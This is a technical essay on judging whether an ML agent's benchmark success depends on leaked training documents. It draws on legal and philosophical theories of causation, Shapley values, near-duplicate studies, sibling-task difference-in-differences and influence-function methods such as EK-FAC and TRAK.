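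One way to rescue the test is to describe the injury in more detail, for example as destruction by two fires with a particular pattern of debris, so that each fire becomes necessary. An experimenter could likewise redefine the agent's success as winning a medal with the variable names from one particular fork. Wright and Puppe object that this assumes the answer, since adding a detail to the description can make anything a cause. Variable names also don't affect whether a benchmark awards a medal.

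The philosopher David Lewis proposed a more elaborate theory in 1973, in which one event depends on an earlier event if it would not have happened without the earlier one, and one event causes another if a chain of such dependences connects them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains how the chain helps with *preemption*, in which one cause acts and a backup doesn't. Two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire when he sees the first pull the trigger. The dictator would have died even without the first assassin, because the second would have fired. But by the time the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already decided not to fire, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin.

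Preemption can occur in training too, because developers often filter out near-duplicates. If the filter keeps the notebook and drops a fork, the notebook preempts the fork. If an experimenter deletes the notebook from the raw data and reruns the filter, the fork will take its place, and the medal rate may not change. Deleting the notebook after filtering could cause a large drop. A report of a removal experiment should therefore state whether the documents were removed before or after filtering.

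The chain doesn't help if all five documents remain in the training data, because no step on the way to the medal depends on the notebook alone. Lewis set such cases aside as "useless as test cases" because people have no firm opinions about them. Wright and Puppe reply that almost everyone does have a firm opinion, which is that both fires are causes.

Lewis later extended the theory to chance events. An event depends on an earlier one if its chance would have been much lower without the earlier one. This definition suits agents better, since they win medals on only some attempts, but a medal still does not depend on a single notebook if deleting that notebook lowers the medal rate only from 60% to 59%.

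### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Richard Wright developed the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set") in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) to handle such cases. A condition is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome and would not have been enough without it. For the house, one such set contains the first fire, oxygen, fuel and a suitable wind, but not the second fire. That set would not have been enough without the first fire, so the first fire is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second fire.

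For the agent, the set could contain the notebook, everything that taught the model to program, and the tools it used during the run. If the set excludes the other four accounts of the solution, the notebook is necessary, so it is a cause of the medal. Each of the other four accounts passes the test in the same way.

But oxygen also passes the NESS test, and so does every document the model needed to learn Python. Wright and Puppe accept this, following John Stuart Mill, who held that people single out one condition as "the" cause for their own purposes, without any scientific basis. An experimenter who uses the test therefore needs another reason to treat the notebook as a leak and a software manual as education.

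The test also concerns what actually happened, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. In an example from Wright and Puppe, someone drinks a slow but lethal poison and is killed with an axe before the poison takes effect. The axe is the cause of death, although the victim was going to die anyway. By the same reasoning, if an agent copies a solution that it could easily have worked out alone, the copied notebook is a cause of the medal. Yet the score is accurate, because the agent would have won the medal without any account of the solution. Replacing the removal standard with the NESS test would therefore give up the removal standard's main advantage, which is that it excludes leaks that make no difference to the score.

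The law has a separate rule for this, which Wright and Puppe call the "no worse off" limitation. A wrongdoer who caused an injury may escape liability if it would almost certainly have happened anyway through conditions for which no one is responsible. An arsonist might escape liability if lightning would have caused the same damage, but not if a second arsonist would have. Likewise, the notebook's role can be discounted if the model's general ML competence would almost certainly have earned the medal anyway, but not if the model would have needed another copy of the same answer. The right comparison is therefore with a model trained on none of the five documents. This comparison estimates what the score would have been without the leak, though it does not identify which document caused the medal.

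### The notebook as a set of equations

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, represent a situation with variables and equations. Here, each document has a variable that equals 1 if the document was in the training data and 0 otherwise, and success equals 1 if at least one of these variables is 1. Testing whether the notebook is a cause of success means setting its variable to 0 and checking whether success changes, possibly while holding some other variables fixed.

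The result depends on which fixed values the definition allows. The original Halpern–Pearl definition allows other variables to be held at values they did not actually have. If the other four documents are set to 0, the success depends on the notebook, so the notebook is a cause. Halpern changed this in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes the new version as extending the but-for test by holding other variables only at their actual values. The other four documents then stay at 1, and the notebook alone is not a cause. All five documents together are a cause, because setting them all to 0 removes the success and setting any smaller group to 0 does not.

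The modified definition comes closest to what an experimenter can do with a real corpus. It also handles the near-duplicate filter correctly. The fork was already absent from the filtered data, so we can leave it out when we delete the notebook.

Halpern and Pearl stress that a causal claim is true only relative to a causal model. An experimenter could replace the five variables with a single variable for whether the solution appears anywhere in the corpus, and the ordinary but-for test would then work. Choosing the target documents is also a modeling decision, and the experimenter has to make it before running the experiment.

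### Five copies and a medal rate

Real copies rarely guarantee success, so suppose the experimenter has measured the medal rate with each number of documents, from zero to five, left in training. Suppose also that the five documents are equally useful.

| Copies left | Medal rate | Drop from the latest removal | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | – | 0 |
| 4 | 59% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 58% | 1 | 2 |
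| 2 | 54% | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 45% | 9 | 15 |
| 0 | 20% | 25 | 40 |

The *leave-one-out effect* of each document is 1 point, so the five effects sum to 5 points, far below the *leave-group-out effect* of 40 points, which is measured by removing all five at once. Summing individual effects can also overestimate the joint effect. Adding one document to a corpus with none of the others raises the medal rate by 25 points, and five times that is 125 points, more than three times the joint effect.

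Removing the group also takes far fewer retrained models than testing its members one by one, because a large drop is easier to detect than a small one.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, divides the joint effect among the documents. Imagine adding the documents to the corpus one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much each one raises the medal rate when it arrives. A document's Shapley value is its average contribution:

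> φ(*i*) = average over all orders of [*v*(documents before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(documents before *i*)]

where *v* is the medal rate after training with those documents. In the example, each document is equally likely to arrive first, second, third, fourth or fifth, so its value is (25 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 1)/5 = 8 points. The five values add up to exactly 40.

Shapley values can also expose a document that doesn't belong in the group. If the experimenter adds a soup recipe to the five documents and removes all six, the medal rate still falls by 40 points. Wright and Puppe make this objection to testing several conditions as a lump, since an irrelevant one can pass by being grouped with real causes. The recipe's Shapley value is zero, because it contributes nothing in any order. (The modified Halpern–Pearl definition excludes it too, by allowing no unnecessary members.)

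But a low Shapley value does not show that a document is harmless. If 40 equally useful copies produced the same 40-point effect, each would have a value of 1 point. A rule that flagged documents above 5 points would flag all five copies in the first corpus but none of these 40, although both sets inflate the score equally.

Exact calculation also takes a lot of compute. Five documents can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and each combination needs at least one trained model unless the documents are interchangeable. Twenty documents have more than a million combinations. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) therefore consider exact methods of this kind too computationally demanding for routine use in pretraining.

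### Similar examples in real retraining experiments

Adding up the effects of individual examples can also fail in small models. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) chose groups of very similar training examples and retrained without each group, using six combinations of dataset and model. They then checked how well several estimates ranked the groups by their real effect. Summing the estimated effects of individual examples worked well in some cases, but in others the resulting ranking was almost unrelated to the real one. Including a term for the overlap between each pair of examples improved the rank correlation in all six, by as much as 0.67.

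Pairs may not be enough for a solution with many copies. In the table above, removing any two documents lowers the medal rate by 2 points, which is exactly the sum of their separate effects. A correction that considered only pairs removed from the full corpus would find no overlap and still predict a 5-point drop for all five. The large effect appears only when few copies are left. (The same redundancy distorts the scores that attribution methods give to single documents.)

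In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers on data that included a few target images, such as handwritten digits, and in some cases altered versions of them. They then retrained from scratch without one of the targets and tried to reconstruct that image from the new model. The reconstruction still resembled the target only when the data included the altered versions.

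The retrained model never saw the target, so the reconstruction did not depend on the target itself. The resemblance must come from the altered versions, which shared information with the target. Xu and colleagues conclude that retraining can fail to remove all of an example's influence, but that wording is misleading under the removal standard. In their language-model tests, which used 50 paraphrases of each target, similar examples also made forgetting harder. Those tests used approximate unlearning because retraining would have taken too much compute.

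The best evidence for language models comes from Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected 50-token passages for which a model, given the first half, reproduced the second half exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for about 152,000 passages. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and retrained the model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of them.

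Liu and colleagues found that the filter had missed near-duplicates of every surviving passage they investigated. Many passages came from web pages that follow a template, such as plant descriptions and family-name histories. When Bordt and Pawelczyk set up a replication, they also found that much of the memorized text was software licenses and other boilerplate. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a Kaggle solution would survive, but it does show that a model can still write a text after every exact copy has been deleted from its training data.

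Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn an answer even if no single document contains the whole of it. They took short texts that were too recent to be in the models' training data and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one experiment, they replaced about half of the original tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 500 million parameters could reproduce the original text exactly. Similarly, forum posts that each quote part of a winning program might teach a model the whole program, even though an experimenter checking the posts one by one could reasonably pass them all.

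### Removing the whole group

Removing every copy together is the obvious reply to the overdetermination objection. In the five-document example, this reveals the full 40-point effect. However, it is difficult to find all the copies and to decide what counts as a copy.

In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for songs and books. They define a work's *corpus footprint* as all the text that may help a model continue it. For the song "Never Gonna Give You Up", they found matching text in at least 147 documents of one mid-training corpus. Such text also appears elsewhere on the web, for example in a Python file that stores the lyrics, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review that works the chorus into a description of a sandwich. A search for lyrics pages would miss most of these.

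Some of a work's footprint can be older than the work. The Weeknd's song "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, and about 20% of the song matched seven-word sequences in a corpus that predates the song's release. Kaggle solutions also combine new ideas with old ones, such as the standard advice to keep each patient's scans together.

Jha and colleagues then tried to make models stop reproducing 50 chosen works without affecting others. With one unlearning algorithm, training examples taken from search results reduced the passages that models could reproduce by about 21% for the chosen works and 23 to 26% for the rest. Using the chosen texts directly reduced them by 99.4% for the chosen works and 86.3% for the rest, and lowered average scores on general tests by 5.5 points. Some of the unintended loss surely comes from the algorithm, so retraining without the same texts might do less harm.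 But the results show that having the exact text of an answer is not enough to remove it without other losses.

Liu and colleagues measured how much more of a corpus a filter removes as it gets broader. Deleting only exact copies of the memorized passages removed about 0.05% of the tokens. Deleting any text that shared 10 consecutive tokens with a passage removed 1.6%. Lowering the threshold to five tokens removed 31%, and the retrained model could still complete about 1% of the passages, most of which were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The filter covered a huge number of passages at once, so filtering for a single competition would remove far less text. But five-token sequences are often common phrases, and a filter that catches every possible trace of an answer will also remove a lot of ordinary writing.

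### Where the group ends

Suppose the experimenter keeps widening the group for the medical scan competition and also tests each retrained model on a mix of other competitions. The results might look like this:

| Text removed from training | Medals in this competition | Medals in other competitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% |
| The winner's notebook | 59% | 50% |
| All five accounts of the solution | 20% | 50% |
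| Also all advice on keeping related examples together | 8% | 43% |
| Also everything about medical images | 4% | 40% |
| Everything about machine learning | 0% | 0% |

Dependence rises from 1 point to 60 as the group of target documents grows. This will happen in any competition that requires ML knowledge, because a model that has learned none will win no medals. If the target documents include everything that helps the agent succeed, every medal counts as contaminated, even those won by an agent that learned only from textbooks. An experimenter who can choose any group could therefore reach almost any verdict on contamination.

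Xu and colleagues suggest also removing the images most similar to the target, but similarity alone does not provide a natural cutoff, so someone has to choose one. Researchers who try to make a model forget an algorithm have to set the same boundary, which they call the forget-closure.

A more defensible rule is to include a document if it describes a solution to this particular competition, regardless of author or wording. The rule covers forks, write-ups, synthetic copies and a rival's independent account of the same solution, but not general advice about splitting medical data. Publication dates can help, since a textbook published before the competition cannot describe how someone won it. Some cases remain unclear, such as a later paper that presents the winning method as a general technique and mentions the competition in one table.

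The results on other competitions provide a partial check. In the table, removing all five accounts lowers the medal rate from 60% to 20% but doesn't change the rate on the other competitions, which suggests that the model lost an answer and kept its general skill. The next step also lowers the rate on the other competitions, so its extra 12 points of dependence include some ordinary ML knowledge. An experimenter could publish the full series of results, so that readers who would draw the boundary elsewhere can find the figure for their choice. The series could include a control that removes the same amount of unrelated text at each step.

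## When removing a document removes a method and not just an answer

The removal standard can miss contamination when several documents contain the same answer. The opposite objection is that it counts ordinary learning as contamination. For example, nearly every ML task needs an optimizer, the rule for changing a model's parameters at each training step. Without the paper that introduced a very good optimizer, an agent might do slightly worse on hundreds of tasks otherwise unrelated to the paper. If that paper is the target document, some of the agent's successes on all those tasks count as contaminated. The same problem arose with the bird-call paper in a single competition.

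The optimizer Muon comes close to this case. It came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on one machine with eight graphics processors. By May 2025, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns the contest into a test for agents and notes that Muon also helps in training much larger models. An agent that had never encountered Muon would therefore be at a disadvantage in training those models as well as in the speedrun.

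Training data can also help with tasks whose answers it doesn't contain. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained on abstract sequences generated by simple rules before they trained on algorithmic tasks. One kind of sequence improved their ability to find information in a long text, and another improved addition with the digits reversed. Shuffling the sequences eliminated the gain even though the tokens stayed the same, so the models must have learned from the structure. Findings about ordinary program code are less consistent. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which code in pretraining improved reasoning in other subjects, but reaches a different conclusion from its own experiments, which divided the corpus more finely.

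### Answers to this task only

A defender of the standard can reply that only documents containing answers to the task under test should count as target documents. The optimizer paper is then not a target document for any of the hundreds of tasks, so it doesn't invalidate their scores. Under this rule, a document contaminates a particular task, not a benchmark or a model. The winning notebook from one competition is a target document for that competition but not for the next.

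I think this reply is right for most Kaggle competitions, but it makes testing more expensive. Each of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench needs its own target documents and retrained models. An experimenter could save money by removing the solutions to many competitions at once, but losing a method from one solution might then lower the score on another competition.

Replication tasks are a harder test of the reply because the agent has to reproduce the method. Starace and colleagues give PaperBench agents the paper but not the authors' code, so the code is the natural target document. If the replication score falls after retraining without the code, the agent has probably lost implementation details, and the defender can reasonably call that a lost answer.

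By contrast, in each of the speedrun's 19 tasks, the agent gets the script behind one record and has to make training faster, with or without a hint about what the next record holder did. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers. If the next record cut the time from 30 minutes to 25 and the agent reaches 27, it scores 60%.

One of those records introduced the Muon optimizer. Without a hint, the answer to that task is Muon, so any document that gives the answer also teaches the method. The defender can still count the success lost on this task as contamination and ignore losses on other tasks. That is right if the task is meant to measure invention. But limiting the target documents to those that give answers no longer separates the answer from the method, since the agent may also have learned a good deal about optimizers in general from the same pages.

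### Where models learn procedures

How often this problem arises depends on whether models get their methods from a few documents or from many. The best-known evidence comes from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and gave each 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model got simple arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one got linear equations, and both got questions about the slope of a line between two points.

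They then sampled 5 million documents from the pretraining data, or about 2.5 billion tokens. For each question, they ranked these documents with an influence function, which uses gradients to estimate how the model's output would change if a document were removed from training.

For the smaller model, the 500 highest-ranked documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The sample did contain parts of the reasoning answers outside the top 500. When Ruis and colleagues searched some of it, they found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one.

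The documents that ranked highly for reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents included a formula or a program for computing slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line. A document that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed, whereas the influential documents for each factual question were mostly different. Single documents also usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained.

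If this is how models learn methods, the objection is weaker than it appears. Many web pages explain slopes, just as many explain base-10 addition, so success doesn't depend on any one of them. The objection is strongest for methods with few sources, such as a newly published optimizer, and ML research benchmarks unfortunately favor recent methods.

Nobody retrained either model without the slope documents, so the documents' influence remains an estimate. Ruis and colleagues did check such estimates on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading questions, then fine-tuned it again with 2,000 of them removed. Accuracy was 38% after they removed the most influential examples and 57% after they removed examples at random. On a second reading test, with 2,500 of 10,000 examples removed, the figures were 74% and 81%.

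The sample was also a small part of the pretraining data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Still, this early result concerns school mathematics in models much weaker than today's agents, and it may not apply to how an agent solves a research task.

Later work only partly supports this picture. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that hard math problems and easy programming problems helped with reasoning in both subjects. But Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, found that a related measure mostly tracks format. They rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats and compared the gradients, the parameter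 changes that each example would cause. The similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same format, but near zero for the same benchmark in two very different formats.

Kim and colleagues point out that they studied fine-tuning examples while Ruis and colleagues studied pretraining documents, so the two results do not directly conflict. Ruis and colleagues also tested questions that looked like their reasoning questions but required no reasoning, and mostly did not find the same pattern of shared influence. However, they concluded that the formatting of the steps explained some of that pattern. A high influence score is therefore weak evidence that a document taught a method.

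A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that removing a document can remove a method. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, invented short arithmetic programs that no model could have seen before. They trained models first on the code of 100 programs with worked examples of running them, then on the code of 100 other programs without examples. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced the right output 37% of the time on average when given an input and a reference to one of the programs from the second stage. It had scored zero before training, and either stage alone achieved little.

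After the first stage, reading one program's code was about as useful as up to 100 worked examples of running it, though the models were still less reliable than when they could refer to the code. A repository could evidently teach an agent a usable procedure without containing a solution to any benchmark task. A search for answers would miss that repository, but removing it could still lower the agent's scores.

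### Gains that stop at the benchmark

Some training data teaches a model more than individual answers but less than a general method. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school math questions of one style with a model that has seen 10,000. Neither has seen the answer to the next question, but the first model may have to reason its way to it, while the second can complete a familiar pattern.

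In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with *semantic duplicates*, training examples that pose essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of beginner programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the harder problems in a CodeForces test set. No single standard decontamination method caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

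They then split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, supplied the worked reasoning. The MuSR items were all murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, including on a related benchmark chosen as a control.

| Fine-tuning data | Items with duplicates | Held-out items | Related benchmark |
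|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, heavily altered stories | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, rewritten solutions | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR result *shallow generalization*. The model has presumably learned how this benchmark builds its mysteries and how to work through them. The result can't be pure recall, because the model improved just as much on mysteries it had never trained on. It doesn't look like general competence either, since the model got no better at another set of detective puzzles. Fine-tuning on the non-duplicate texts most similar to MuSR made little difference, so the subject matter alone did not produce the gain.

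The evidence for "shallow" is weaker than the evidence for "generalization". Olmo 3 scored 28% on the other detective puzzles, where guessing would score about 24%, so those puzzles may have been too hard to show any improvement. The rewritten MBPP solutions also raised the score on HumanEval, the related benchmark, which suggests the model learned some ordinary programming. The ZebraLogic results are difficult to interpret because about half of that benchmark was already in Olmo 3's training data.

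A second experiment used a more realistic rate of duplication. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, so they fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the held-out mysteries than the same models fine-tuned on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the clean version got worse during training. The rate is also realistic only for beginner programming problems like those in MBPP, because the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

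These results are a problem for the defender's reply. As with the leaked TruthfulQA questions, the verdict depends on the choice of target documents. Counting only a mystery's own duplicates gives a dependence close to zero, while counting all the MuSR duplicates gives about 21 points. With the narrow choice, we would accept a score that is probably weak evidence of the model's ability to solve other mysteries.

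The benefit to held-out questions varies by test. In the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues found little or no benefit on most tests but a large one on ELLie, where many held-out questions shared their first sentence with planted ones.

### Comparing a task with its siblings

An experimenter can estimate how much of a drop in success comes from losing the answer and how much from losing the method by also testing *sibling tasks*, which need the same method but have different answers. Suppose the target documents are the winning team's paper and code for the bird-call competition, and the siblings are new tasks with recordings of frogs and insects. The experimenter retrains the model without the documents, then tests the original and retrained models on the bird-call task and its siblings.

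| | With the documents | Without them | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-call competition | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Sibling tasks | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The documents contain no answers to the sibling tasks, so the drop of 0.08 there estimates the cost of losing the method. The rest of the drop on the bird-call competition is specific to its answer:

> recall-specific drop = (0.70 − 0.30) − (0.50 − 0.42) = 0.32

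An agent that had learned the method but not the bird-call answer would have an expected win rate of 0.38. Most of the benefit came from the answer. If the siblings had fallen from 0.50 to 0.12, the recall-specific drop would be only 0.02, and the agent would have lost little besides the method. Economists call this double comparison a difference in differences.

The term "recall-specific" is slightly too narrow. The drop includes anything useful only for the bird-call task, such as knowing that one microphone was faulty, even if the agent never reproduces the team's code.

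The calculation assumes that losing the method lowers success by the same number of points on both kinds of task, but it might instead lower success by the same proportion. The siblings do 0.50/0.42 = 1.19 times as well with the method, so restoring the method but not the answer would raise the bird-call agent's success rate from 0.30 to about 0.36, and the recall-specific drop would be 0.34. The two assumptions give nearly the same result here. They would differ more if the agent almost never succeeded without the documents, because 1.19 times a tiny success rate is still tiny.

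The siblings must also depend on the method as much as the target task does. If frogs are easy to identify without the method, scores on the frog task will hardly change when the document is removed, and the experimenter will wrongly attribute the effect of losing the method to recall. The same error occurs if the siblings are old competitions whose solutions are still in the training data, since the agent can recall those solutions instead of using the method. Newly written siblings avoid this second problem.

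Another error arises if the siblings are too similar to the target task. In the MuSR experiment with exact copies, the held-out mysteries are siblings of the ones with duplicates, and the double comparison gives 21.9 − 21.3 = 0.6 points. An experimenter relying on this result would attribute nearly the whole gain to a transferable method, although the model may have learned only how to handle MuSR. For exact copies of MBPP problems, the same calculation gives 14.2 points, which suggests mostly recall. Experimenters therefore need some siblings from outside the benchmark, on tasks where the agent succeeds often enough for a drop to show.

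Random variation also makes the double comparison less precise than a single drop. If identical training runs differ by about 10 percentage points on each task, as in the earlier example, a single drop measured with four models on each side has a standard error of 7 points. With one sibling and independent errors, the double comparison has a standard error of 10 points. Averaging over ten siblings reduces this to about 7.4 points and requires more runs of the agent but no more retraining.

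### Tasks without siblings

Some tasks have no siblings that can be solved by the same method. The winning method in a competition may exploit an accident in the dataset, such as file names that reveal the labels, and may not work on any other task. An experimenter could build a new dataset with a similar flaw, but it would be hard to make the flaw equally easy to notice. The method may also be so specialized that agents fail every other task that needs it, whether or not they trained on the documents.

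For a replication task, the experimenter can give the method to both models instead of looking for siblings. PaperBench does this by providing the paper. A model retrained without the paper or the code can still read the paper in its instructions, so most of the remaining drop in performance should come from removing the code. This works less well if training on the paper taught the model something it can't learn from reading the paper once.

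The Muon record has no useful sibling tasks, because the answer is itself a method. If the sibling task were to speed up the training of an image classifier, the best answer might also be to use Muon. Suppose removing every document about Muon lowers success from 0.60 to 0.20 on the speedrun task and from 0.50 to 0.12 on the classifier task. The drops are 0.40 and 0.38, so the double comparison counts only 0.02 as recall. That is sensible if the task is meant to test whether an agent can apply what it has learned. If the task is meant to test whether an agent can invent a better optimizer, the whole drop of 0.40 counts against the score, because the agent with the documents already knew the invention.

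## Estimating a document's effect without retraining

Retraining measures dependence directly, but few people can afford to retrain a large model even once. *Training data attribution* means any method that scores training documents by their contribution to a model's output, and many of these methods are meant to predict the result of retraining from a model that already exists. The best known is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). It calculates how the finished model would change if one document counted slightly less in training, then extrapolates to removing the document entirely.

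### Deriving the influence function

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the training documents, θ the model's parameters and L(z, θ) the loss on document z. Assume that training finds θ\*, the parameters with the lowest average loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives the derivation in four steps.

1. Change the weight of one document, z, by a small amount ε. Training now minimizes

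   > (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

   Setting ε to −1/n deletes z.

2. The *gradient* ∇L is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the lowest point every slope is zero, so

   > (1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

3. The solution θ moves as ε changes. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

   > H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ\*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

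   H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ\*. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

4. Multiplying by −1/n gives the estimated shift in the parameters when z is deleted. To find the effect on a query q, such as a test question with its answer, multiply that shift by the query's own gradient:

   > change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

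The ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products. A positive result means that deleting z would make the model worse at q.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which is its prediction for each of 100 measurements, and the loss on a measurement y is ½(θ − y)². The best θ is the average, say 6. One measurement is 16, so its gradient is 6 − 16 = −10. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so H = 1. Deleting the measurement should move θ by −10/100 = −0.1, to 5.9, and the exact new average is 5.899. For a query whose true value is 7, the gradient is 6 − 7 = −1. The predicted rise in loss is (−1) × 1 × (−10)/100 = 0.1, and the exact rise is 0.106.

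With a larger H, the same document would move θ less, because the other data would hold it more firmly in place.

The estimate is good here because deleting one measurement in a hundred is a small change. If 20 of the 100 measurements were 16 and the average were still 6, adding up the 20 separate predictions would give a rise in loss of 2.0, but deleting all 20 would raise the loss by 5.6.

### Making the calculation affordable

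The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, so it is too large to store or invert. Its inverse may not exist anyway, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with the *Gauss–Newton matrix*, a related matrix with no negative curvature, and make it invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal, which is called *damping*.

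K-FAC approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix one layer at a time, replacing each layer's part of the table with two much smaller tables, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer in the smallest GPT-2 with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full table would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small ones have about 10 million between them. EK-FAC makes another pass through the data to correct K-FAC's estimate of the curvature in each direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters, and Ruis and colleagues used it in their study of reasoning.

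TRAK instead compresses each document's gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This produces a much shorter list of numbers and roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. TRAK then estimates the curvature from these short lists. TrackStar also compresses gradients, layer by layer, and estimates curvature from both the training documents and the queries. It scales every gradient to the same length so that a few documents with huge gradients don't rank first for every query.

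Even compressed gradients take up a lot of disk space. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) needed 575 GiB to store them for 232,585 blocks of text with an earlier method, LoGRA. Their method, LoRIF, stores each compressed gradient as the product of two thin tables. For the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, this reduced storage from 1,639 GiB to 81 GiB with a small loss of quality.

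Estimating every document's effect without retraining still requires computing a gradient for each one, which takes about as much computation as training on all of them once. For a model that saw most of its pretraining corpus only once, scoring the whole corpus could therefore take about as much computation as retraining. The developer can reuse the stored gradients for many queries, whereas retraining would have to be repeated for each query. Even so, most studies score only a sample of the corpus or only the fine-tuning data.

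### Following the training run

*Unrolled differentiation* avoids the assumption that training ended at a minimum. It follows the effect of one document through every step of the actual run. In the one-parameter example, let r be the change in θ caused by leaving out the measurement of 16. If each step uses all the data, the change after the next step is

> r(next) = (1 − ηH) r + ηg/n

where η is the learning rate and g is the measurement's gradient at that step. The first term shrinks the effect left over from earlier steps, while the second adds the effect of leaving the measurement out of this one. After many steps, r settles at g/(nH), which is −0.1, the same answer as before.

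*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of this result. If training runs long enough with suitably shrinking steps and settles at a minimum, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, apart from movements along directions in which the loss is flat. This requires less than the textbook derivation does, because the loss may have many minima. In a small regression task, the two methods' predictions correlated at about 0.9 late in training.

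A notebook may appear once, early in pretraining, after which its effect fades as the model trains on other text. Unrolling can account for this, but the influence function uses only the final parameters, so it doesn't account for when the model trained on the notebook.

MAGIC is an unrolling method, and SOURCE approximates unrolling with less computing. In the experience of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, unrolling tends to work better than influence functions but takes more computing. Sindlinger and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison because neither scales well to many queries.

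### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers often grade attribution methods with the *linear datamodeling score*. They train a model on each of many random subsets of the training data, often half of it at a time. For each query, they add up the attribution scores of the documents in a subset to predict how well that subset's model will do. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

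Li and colleagues calculated it for the smallest GPT-2, using 487 queries. The table includes a dot product of compressed gradients, which ignores curvature.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Time to score all queries |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 241 seconds |
| Dot product | 0.06 | 210 seconds |

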